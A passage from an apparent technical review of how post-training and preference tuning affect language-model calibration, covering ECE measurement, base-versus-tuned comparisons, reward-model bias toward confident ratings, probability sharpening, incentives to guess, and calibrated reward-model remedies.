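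How much this matters in practice is less clear. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) found that binned ECE closely tracked a smoothed version on trained image classifiers. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, binned and smooth ECE were 9.42% and 9.44% for the original model and 2.59% and 2.60% after temperature scaling. Binned ECE is often good enough when confidences spread over a continuous range. That evidence comes from image classifiers, however, and we can infer little from it about language models that state a handful of round numbers. Smooth ECE also fails to penalize useless confidence, since the constant in Chidambaram and Ge's experiment scored 0.18% on both measures.

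### What a before-and-after comparison should report

A fair test of a correction needs the same questions, method of obtaining confidence and bins for both models. Researchers should also say how they count refusals and answers in the wrong format. In Tan and colleagues' work, one model often broke the required format, which lowered its accuracy and distorted its measured calibration.

The comparison should then report accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC for each model, along with its confidence histogram, because these are only useful when read together. If ECE falls while accuracy and AUROC hold steady and the histogram shifts towards lower values, the correction has probably worked. If AUROC falls towards 0.5 and the histogram narrows to a spike, the correction has replaced informative confidence with an average. If accuracy rises and the histogram doesn't move, the model answers better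 but its confidence is no more informative. The Brier score helps weigh a gain in calibration against a loss of discrimination, especially if the paper reports its calibration and resolution terms separately.

Every number needs an error bar, and a common way to compute one is the bootstrap. This method draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, recomputes the measure, and repeats the process many times. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 draws to get 90% intervals. For a before-and-after comparison, each draw should use the same questions for both models and record the difference between them, so that a batch of hard questions affects both equally. Tan and colleagues sampled 16 responses to most questions. With data like this, each draw should select whole questions and keep all their responses together, because 16 attempts at one question provide much less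 information than single attempts at 16 different ones.

The bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies but doesn't remove its bias, so a narrow interval around an ECE of 0.05 on a few hundred questions may still exclude the true value. Researchers can address this by using more questions, correcting the estimate for bias, or reporting the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get by chance.

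## What happens to calibration when a model is preference-tuned

Early comparisons found good calibration before tuning and poor calibration after it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and on BIG Bench, a large, varied set of tasks. They also did well on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are deliberately tempting. Calibration generally improved with model size, and a few solved examples in the prompt helped.

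The result depends on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model was biased against that option, and even twenty solved examples didn't remove the bias. P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, was typically close to 50% without examples and became reasonably calibrated only with them. When researchers call a base model well calibrated, they usually mean that the probabilities it gives to the answer letters match its accuracy on questions in a suitable format. The model's other confidence estimates may be much less reliable.

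In a quick experiment, the team also tested a version of these models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor on three evaluations, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed all three. This means dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. For example, if the tuned model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first becomes about 0.68 and the others about 0.11 each. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

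The same temperature worked on three different tests, so RLHF had probably sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount on each without otherwise distorting them. Earlier tests of gender bias supported this explanation, because RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

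OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training (everything a developer does after pretraining). Both plots use the model's probabilities for the option letters on the same subset of MMLU. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. But tuning can also make a model's answers more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the version after RLHF did much better, though OpenAI did not check whether the tuning data contained TruthfulQA questions.

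The GPT-4 plots count every option, including those the model didn't choose, which makes overconfidence look smaller. For example, if a model puts 0.9 on its chosen option and is right 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2. The other three options share the remaining 0.1 but contain the right answer 30% of the time, so their gaps average about 0.07. The average gap over all four options is 0.1, half of what an ECE based on chosen answers would give. Kadavath and colleagues also plot every option, but they compute ECE from the chosen one alone.

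### Base models and their released versions

Plots from two companies are too few to show how general the effect is. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven base models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families with their official tuned versions. They later added Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question instead of four.

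| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy (%) | Tuned ECE | Tuned accuracy + ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 11.2 | 0.07 | 14.2 | 0.66 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 27.9 | 0.02 | 29.8 | 0.64 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 93 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 49.4 | 0.04 | 47.8 | 0.48 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 28.7 | 0.06 | 28.1 | 0.33 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 32.1 | 0.04 | 32.8 | 0.47 | 80 |
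| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 43.6 | 0.06 | 43.1 | 0.45 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32.7 | 0.06 | 37.7 | 0.19 | 57 |

ECE rose in every row. Accuracy changed by no more than three points in the Gemma and Qwen models, so lower accuracy can't explain their higher ECE. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is again an upper estimate of average confidence. The effect is clearest in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, whose average confidence was at most about 30% before tuning and about 94% after it, while its accuracy rose by two points.

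Larger tuned Gemma models have lower ECEs because they are right more often. Their confidence barely changes with size, staying between 93% and 96% from 4 to 27 billion parameters (last column).

Hu and colleagues measured average confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It rose from around 40% in the base Gemma models to over 90% in the tuned ones, while the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

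Calibration can worsen even when tuning improves accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that require multi-step reasoning, tuning raised the same model's accuracy from 54.3% to 63.3%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.022 to 0.325. Tuning also brought gains that multiple-choice tests don't measure. The model's score for following explicit instructions, such as a minimum length, rose from 19% to 77%, and its accuracy on the hardest competition mathematics problems from 16% to 56%.

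These comparisons show that calibration deteriorates between the base model and the released model, but not at which stage. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for any post-training aimed at alignment, which can include SFT, preference tuning and other reinforcement learning, so any of these could cause the deterioration. They report only accuracy and ECE, not discrimination. They propose merging the weights of the base and tuned models as a remedy.

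### Token probabilities and the preference stage

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers need to compare the same model just before and just after it. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B called Tulu through pretraining, SFT and DPO. They say that pretrained models are typically well calibrated and that calibration deteriorates during preference tuning. After DPO, the Tulu model had an ECE of 0.195 and an accuracy of 62% on 2,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams.

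They tested three other tuned models on the same questions and all four on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Tuned model | ECE, mixed questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 0.195 | 62.3 | 0.121 | 78.1 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.142 | 43.4 | 0.085 | 52.3 |
| Olmo 2 (7B) | 0.156 | 62.1 | 0.133 | 66.4 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.201 | 63.3 | 0.132 | 75.7 |

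Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose models with notably poor calibration, so these figures can't establish how common the problem is. Vicuna is also a doubtful example of preference tuning. It is listed as an RLHF model, but the paper's appendix describes a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT. If the appendix is right, an ECE of 0.14 can arise without preference tuning.

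In a controlled experiment, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026, *Know When You're Wrong*) trained three copies of the released, already tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on the same data for the same number of steps. They trained one with SFT, one with DPO, and one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method related to PPO. They tested the copies on seven tasks, measuring confidence by the probability of the answer label for classification questions and by P(True) for mathematics and trivia. The table gives averages over all seven tasks, and its last column is calculated as before.

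| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 | 94.5 |
| After SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 | 85.4 |
| After GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 | 94.1 |
| After DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 | 93.0 |

Xie and colleagues' averages only partly support their conclusion that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. ECE fell under both methods, mostly because accuracy rose while confidence barely changed. AUROC stayed the same under GRPO but fell under DPO, with the largest drop on grade-school arithmetic, from 0.773 to 0.629.

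Xie and colleagues say Qwen3 was already overconfident when their experiment began, because its developers had finished its training with GRPO, which explains why there was so little further damage. More reinforcement learning or DPO left most of the overconfidence in place, while SFT on the same data removed most of it. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning or DPO makes a well-calibrated model overconfident. The training data also came from the seven benchmark tasks, not from people's preferences between chat answers, so the result may not carry over to ordinary preference tuning.

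There is strong evidence that token probabilities lose calibration during post-training, but weaker evidence that the preference stage alone causes the loss. Kadavath and colleagues point to that stage based on a quick side experiment. Xiao and colleagues also point to it, but they selected models that were already known to be poorly calibrated.

### What sharpened probabilities look like

In another test by Xie and colleagues, a tuned model's confidence was almost always very high or very low. They had Qwen3 4B answer trivia questions from memory and look up documents only when its P(True) fell below a threshold. The released model looked up 25.0% of the questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 30.6% at 0.9, so fewer than 6% of its answers had a confidence between those values. About 69% had a confidence of 0.9 or more, though the model got only 54% of the questions right.

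For the copy that had gone through SFT, the same threshold change raised the share of lookups from 1.6% to 83.5%. Its confidences were spread across the whole range, so an operator could choose how much doubt should trigger a search. With the released model, almost any threshold gave the same result.

Sharpening pushes P(True) towards both ends of the scale. A quarter of the released model's answers had a P(True) below 0.1, and Xie and colleagues found that confidence fell towards zero on the least accurate groups of answers. Sharpening can only raise option-letter confidence, because the chosen option always has at least an equal share of the total. On a four-option question, its normalized confidence can't fall below 0.25. "Overconfidence" therefore describes the result well for multiple-choice tests, but "loss of intermediate values" better describes the change in P(True).

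These confidences are still useful for ranking answers. Xie and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 and average ECEs of 0.11 to 0.26 across five open models.

### Stated confidence

Base models don't reliably give a confidence rating when asked, so researchers can't easily use them as the baseline for studying the confidence a model states in its reply. Instead, they compare the SFT model with its preference-tuned version. This comparison is narrower than Hu and colleagues', but it suits the question better because the two models differ only in the last training stage.

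Leng and colleagues made two such comparisons on CommonsenseQA with publicly available models. They compared a Llama 3 8B model after SFT with the same model after PPO, and Tulu 2 7B after SFT with the same model after DPO. They plotted how often each model stated each confidence level from 0 to 10.

The two SFT models used a fairly wide range of the scale. After preference tuning, they mostly used the top levels, whether the developers had used PPO or DPO. This suggests that the shift isn't specific to one algorithm.

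A histogram crowded at high confidence doesn't by itself prove that calibration got worse, because a model that is right 95% of the time should state high confidence on most questions. Leng and colleagues' training runs help rule out improved accuracy as the full explanation. They applied standard PPO to SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then tested both on six datasets. Accuracy generally rose, but ECE also rose and AUROC fell, so the models' stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

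The prompts in these standard PPO runs never asked for a confidence rating, and no rating earned a reward during PPO, but the models' stated ratings still shifted. Any explanation of stated overconfidence has to account for this side effect as well as for how reward models score answers that contain a rating.

Token probabilities and stated confidence therefore both become more extreme. For token probabilities, the best-documented change is a large rise in ECE between the base model and the release, which Kadavath and colleagues could largely reverse by rescaling with a single temperature. For stated confidence, however, the evidence comes from the preference stage itself and includes a loss of discrimination. Rescaling can't repair that loss because it doesn't change the order of the confidences.

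### Models that keep more of their calibration

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Xiao and colleagues chose the Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because the official version was decently calibrated in their tests. If that is right, two developers' versions of the same model family differed considerably in calibration, and preference tuning does not inevitably cause a severe loss of it.

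The official model is a weaker exception than it first appears, because other measurements show that its calibration is "decent" only compared with other tuned models. In Hu and colleagues' tests, tuning raised its ECE from 0.06 to 0.19 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.06 to 0.32 on GPQA, though the tuned version was still much better calibrated than the Gemma and Qwen models on MMLU-Pro. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found an ECE of 0.17 for the tuned model on ordinary MMLU.

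GLM-4 9B, an open model from China, is a more striking case. Xie and colleagues measured these ECEs for it and for the similarly tested Gemma 3 4B:

| Task | Kind of confidence | GLM-4 (9B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Answer label | 0.016 | 0.357 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer label | 0.025 | 0.295 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | Answer label | 0.037 | 0.154 |
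| AG News (sorting articles by topic) | Answer label | 0.086 | 0.211 |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | P(True) | 0.137 | 0.121 |
| TriviaQA, without documents | P(True) | 0.315 | 0.411 |

On the first three tasks, GLM-4's label probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of a good base model. On trivia, where the model had to judge its own free-text answer, its calibration error was large. We can't tell whether the confidence measure or the task caused the difference, because each task used only one measure. Still, good calibration on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on open-ended ones.

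GLM-4 also counts as an exception only if its developers used reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Xie and colleagues say that nearly all modern models finish training with reinforcement learning, but GLM-4's low ECE could equally reflect a lighter version of that stage. Without a measurement from before tuning, nobody can tell how much calibration GLM-4 lost.

### Larger and newer models

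Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Developers of the strongest commercial models rarely release the base versions, so outside researchers can test only the tuned versions. The GPT-4 plots are therefore valuable, but they describe a model from 2023.

The 2026 audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* also compared finished models, so it can't show whether preference tuning caused their stated overconfidence. Anthropic's near-calibrated result on the clean version of the task still shows that a leading commercial model can state well-calibrated confidence on at least one task.

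A stronger model can have a lower calibration error just because it answers more questions correctly. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the average ECE of Gemma 3 fell from 0.256 at 4 billion parameters to 0.159 at 12 billion, while accuracy rose from 72.1% to 81.7%. The sum of accuracy and ECE stayed just under 98%, so the rise in accuracy accounts for the whole improvement. A frontier model's ECE on these older tests could be very small for the same reason.

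## Why preference tuning makes models overconfident

Researchers have proposed three causes for this overconfidence: reward models give higher scores to answers that sound confident, optimization concentrates probability on a few answers, and right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. These causes can operate together, but they would produce different symptoms, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

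### Reward models favor high ratings

Leng and colleagues tested whether a reward model scores an answer higher just because it comes with a high confidence rating. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. They put their usual request for a rating from 0 to 10 before each prompt and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. The ratings were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so they were unrelated to the answers. The main test covered ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and the DPO version of Tulu 2 7B, which contains an implicit reward model.

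| Answers compared | A sound reward model would prefer | The tested models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected, without ratings | Chosen | Chosen, in most pairs |
| Chosen with a low rating, rejected with a high one | Chosen | Rejected, much more often than without ratings |
| The same chosen answer with a high and a low rating | High rating | High rating |
| The same rejected answer with a high and a low rating | Low rating | High rating |

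Both reward models gave higher scores to answers with high confidence ratings, whether the answers were chosen or rejected. This is reasonable for chosen answers, since a good answer deserves confidence, but it is a problem for rejected ones. Leng and colleagues found the same bias, to varying degrees, in every other reward model they tested. The bias was weaker when they left out the request for a rating.

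A rejected answer isn't always wrong, though. One explains how to detail a car by washing, polishing, waxing and vacuuming it. That is sound advice that presumably lost to a fuller answer, so a high rating for it isn't clearly a mistake. The same test would give stronger evidence if it used questions with known answers.

A biased reward model matters only if training passes the bias on to the chat model. We can check this by comparing two PPO runs that Leng and colleagues did on Llama 3 8B with the same uncorrected reward model. In the standard run, no prompt asked for a confidence rating. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model scored the ratings along with the answers. The table gives averages, calculated from the paper's figures, over the six test datasets when the model answered without reasoning first. The last column is again an upper estimate of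 average confidence.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 51.5 | 0.426 | 0.551 | 94.1 |
| After standard PPO | 54.1 | 0.411 | 0.545 | 95.2 |
| After PPO with ratings scored | 53.8 | 0.459 | 0.506 | 99.7 |

When the reward model scored the confidence ratings, stated confidence rose to almost 100% and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On grade-school arithmetic, where the model got about 10% of the questions right, its results matched those of a model that always states 10 out of 10. Leng and colleagues then used the same prompts with a reward model retrained to remove the bias, and stated confidence on the arithmetic questions was 91.9%. This is good evidence that the bias caused the rise.

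Standard PPO had a much smaller effect. In these tests, estimated average confidence rose by only about a point, and average ECE fell slightly because accuracy improved, although Leng and colleagues describe standard PPO as harming calibration. The bias towards high ratings can't directly explain the small rise in confidence, because no ratings were scored in this run.

The effect of scoring the ratings was also small in Mistral 7B, where the same three estimates were 94.7%, 95.8% and 96.5%. Its training used a different reward model, a lower learning rate and a drift penalty five times as strong, and any of these could account for the difference.

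### Whether human raters dislike doubt

Ordinary preference data contains few numerical ratings, so the bias may come from how raters respond to everyday wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in the four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They counted hedges such as "I think it's" and strengtheners such as "I'm certain it's" in the chosen and rejected texts.

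Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters penalized doubt slightly but didn't reward certainty. Leng and colleagues' test can't distinguish a penalty for doubt from a reward for certainty, because it compares high confidence ratings only with low ones, and not with the same answer without a rating.

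The small penalty for hedging may reflect the fact that hedged answers are often worse, rather than a prejudice against hedging itself. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to answer MMLU questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges. A rater who couldn't check the facts would therefore have some reason to distrust a hedged answer.

The reward model trained on this data was far more biased than the raters. Zhou and colleagues used it to score opening phrases alone as responses to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual pairwise formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual preference corresponds to a gap of only 0.1 or 0.2. The unfinished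 responses may have exaggerated the difference, since such fragments are rare in reward model training.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) controls for differences in answer quality by comparing hedged and direct answers with the same content. All the reward models tested scored wrong answers significantly higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer contained a hedge. LLM judges may have a similar bias, which complicates tests of conversation quality.

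Penalizing hedges is enough to make a model sound sure, because people read plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants only the opening words of an answer and asked them to decide whether to rely on it or look it up. Participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with expressions of certainty, but on hedged answers only about 10% of the time.

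Zhou and colleagues also compared stages of training in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The models used more hedges than strengtheners before RLHF and fewer after it. A model that has learned to leave out "I think" might also give higher numbers when asked to rate its confidence. That would explain why these ratings can shift even when training never scores them, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Leng and colleagues tested the link.

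### Optimization sharpens probabilities

The switch from imitating text to maximizing a reward is a more likely cause of models' overconfidence in the probabilities they give to option letters than a bias towards sure-sounding language. That bias doesn't explain the overconfidence, because "B" sounds no surer than "C".

Pretraining favors calibration because its loss is a proper scoring rule. If "architect" is the next word in 30% of similar contexts, a model that gives it probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.3$. Xie and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its data.

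In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to whole responses. Suppose the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability make up 70% of its output but only 60% of the training text. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.64, and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would make the two shares match and lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier equals the gap between the shares, here 0.10, so the loss is at a minimum only when the gap is zero. A model flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment should therefore end pretraining with a small gap.

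This property is weaker than a low ECE because it holds at a single threshold. It also concerns how often a response occurs in text, and unless the text is accurate, that differs from how often the response is true.

Preference tuning has a different optimum. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal model multiplies each answer's SFT probability by $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. For two answers $a$ and $b$, dividing one probability by the other removes the rescaling:

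$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,a) - R(x,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the SFT model gives $a$ a probability of 0.6 and $b$ 0.4, and the reward model scores $a$ one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, tuning multiplies the odds of $a$ over $b$ by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises them from 1.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The probabilities become about 0.92 and 0.08.

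Whether 92% is overconfident depends on how much evidence a one-point gap provides. In the pairwise formula, that gap means raters prefer $a$ by odds of $e$ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. If those odds also measured the evidence that $a$ is true, a careful reasoner would multiply the original odds of 1.5 by 2.7 and arrive at 80%. Tuning with $\beta = 1$ gives the same result, while $\beta = 0.5$ counts the evidence twice and gives 92%. If the raters' preference is unrelated to whether $a$ is true, the probability should have stayed at 60%.

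Developers often use a much smaller $\beta$. Leng and colleagues used 0.01 for DPO, and initial drift penalties of 0.01 and 0.05 for PPO. At 0.01, a one-point gap multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, so the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the higher-scoring answer. Training runs normally stop long before that point, so the formula gives the direction in which the probabilities move but not their final values.

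Nor does it guarantee sharpening. If the reward model had scored $b$ one point higher, the same tuning would have given $b$ about 83%, which is less extreme than 92%. Probabilities become more extreme overall only if the reward model tends to favor the answers that the SFT model already favored. That is plausible, because a reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. In the simplest case, an answer's reward rises by $k$ for each unit of its log-probability, and the formula becomes

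$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + k/\beta}.$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. It would explain how Kadavath and colleagues could largely correct an RLHF model's calibration on three tests by setting the temperature to 2.5, which corresponds to $k/\beta = 1.5$. Real rewards won't follow the log-probabilities this closely, and sharpening that varied between questions would be harder to undo.

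Xiao and colleagues explain poor calibration by preference collapse, a known problem in which a tuned model favors one answer more strongly than raters do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x) + \pi(y_r \mid x)} > P(\text{raters prefer } y_c \text{ to } y_r).$$

The sharpening formula predicts this for small $\beta$. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer, and the SFT model gives both answers the same probability. At the optimum, the preferred answer gets 70% of their combined probability with $\beta = 1$, 84% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.98% with $\beta = 0.1$.

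Datasets can make collapse worse by recording only the majority's choice. DPO's loss on a pair then keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios grows, so nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing. If the data instead includes the votes of ten raters who split seven to three, the three dissenting votes stop the growth at a finite gap. Xie and colleagues make the related criticism that DPO trains the difference between two answers without constraining the absolute probability of either.

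Xiao and colleagues also argue that collapse spreads to questions unlike those in the preference data. A collapsed model answering a multiple-choice question puts most of its probability on one letter, right or wrong. The overconfidence of the four tuned models they tested fits this account, but anything else that sharpens a model's probabilities would produce it too. A more direct test would track one model through preference tuning and check whether collapse on preference pairs and overconfidence on option letters rise together.

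### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues mainly study hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. They show that a calibrated base model will produce some even if its training text contains no errors. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it can only learn the date from a mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship.

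Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. This would move its responses away from the frequencies in the training text, so Kalai and colleagues expect a well-behaved tuned model to be poorly calibrated in that sense. It could still have a low ECE on the questions it does answer. It is therefore desirable for tuning to change the base model's probabilities somewhat, and only the changes that make confidence a poorer match for accuracy need correcting.

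Most tests discourage "I don't know" because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities a test-taker assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten influential evaluations they reviewed, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its grading scale may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

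Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, show how this affects rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

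Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models from early 2026. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 49% to 42%, while its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who selects models by accuracy would have rejected the change.

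This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much developers have acted on it. The argument also extends beyond preference tuning. It applies most directly to RLVR, where the same right-or-wrong grade is the training reward, and to any stage at which developers choose between models by test score. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that reduce hallucinations.

A model can guess without being overconfident. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has no calibration error, although it hallucinates constantly. One reward that Tan and colleagues analyze gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$ whatever confidence it states. They place this reward at the overconfident end of their range because it is the limit of a series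 of rewards that penalize overconfidence less and less, but on its own it favors overstatement no more than understatement.

A grader that checks only the answer gives "possibly a politician" the same score as "a politician", so it doesn't penalize hedging. Right-or-wrong grading therefore explains why a model answers when it should decline, but the model's confident tone must have another cause.

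### Telling the causes apart

The three causes make different predictions about the two kinds of confidence:

| Cause | Stated confidence | Option-letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's bias against doubt | Rises, whether or not the answer is right | No direct effect |
| Sharpening | Clusters on ratings that were already common | Become more extreme |
| Right-or-wrong grading | No direct effect, but fewer refusals | Become more extreme if the grade is also the training reward |

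Sharpening would make a model give its most common rating more often, whether that rating was high or low. An SFT model that mostly rated its answers 5 out of 10 would give more 5s. Leng and colleagues' SFT models already gave very high ratings, so either sharpening or a biased reward model could explain the rise towards 10. Repeating their experiment with a model whose ratings start near the middle of the scale would distinguish between these explanations.

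Sharpening should push P(True) towards both 0 and 1, while a general bias towards confidence should only raise it. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the released Qwen3 4B's values clustered at both ends, which suggests sharpening, at least in this model.

Repeating the same preference tuning with several values of $\beta$ would test whether sharpening causes the overconfidence in option-letter probabilities. If it does, the probabilities should become more extreme as $\beta$ falls, and rescaling with a single temperature should largely restore them. Removing the reward model's bias while keeping $\beta$ fixed should lower stated confidence but leave the letter probabilities nearly unchanged. Leng and colleagues changed how the reward model scored ratings and found that stated confidence moved, but their calibration tests didn't cover letter probabilities.

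Researchers could test the effect of grading by penalizing wrong answers during training and checking whether the model abstains more often while stating the same confidence in the answers it still gives. Kalai and colleagues ran a simpler test on the four leading models by stating the scoring rule in the prompt. The models generally abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. But when the rule was equivalent to losing three or nine points for each error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Habits from earlier training could explain why they still answered too often after the instructions removed the reward for guessing, but so could poor estimates of their own accuracy.

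## Calibrated reward models and their effect on accuracy

If a biased reward model causes a chat model to overstate its confidence, correcting the reward should reduce the overstatement. Leng and colleagues tried this in three ways. PPO-M retrains the reward model, PPO-C adjusts the existing reward model's scores during training, and CDPO builds the correction into DPO. All three need only ordinary preference data, not an answer key, so developers can apply them to essays and advice as well as exam questions. The drawback is that the training signal doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

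### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

For PPO-M, Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 preference pairs from each of twelve open datasets. Where a dataset scored its answers, they kept the pairs with the widest gap between chosen and rejected. They added rating requests and random ratings as in their bias test, with one high-rated and one low-rated copy of every answer. Finally, they fine-tuned an existing reward model on the loss

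$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R(\hat x, y_c, h) - R(\hat x, y_c, l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(R(\hat x, y_r, l) - R(\hat x, y_r, h)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat x$ is the prompt with the rating request, $h$ a high rating and $l$ a low one. The first term teaches the reward model to score a chosen answer higher when its rating is high. The second teaches the opposite for a rejected answer.

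Neither term compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, so the fine-tuning could have damaged the reward model's original skill. It didn't, judging by the counts for the Llama 3 8B reward model on RewardBench, given here as percentages:

| Comparison | Preference measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected answer, no ratings | Chosen | 83% | 82% |
| Same chosen answer, high and low rating | High rating | 97% | 64% |
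| Same rejected answer, high and low rating | High rating | 94% | 38% |
| Chosen answer rated low, rejected answer rated high | Chosen | 48% | 69% |

The retrained model no longer favors high ratings for every answer, but its new preference is weak. It still favors the wrong rating for more than a third of answers, whether chosen or rejected.

The loss also does little to determine which number a model should state. A 7 on a chosen answer satisfies it as well as a 10 does. High ratings again ran from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3, so ratings from 4 to 6 never appeared.

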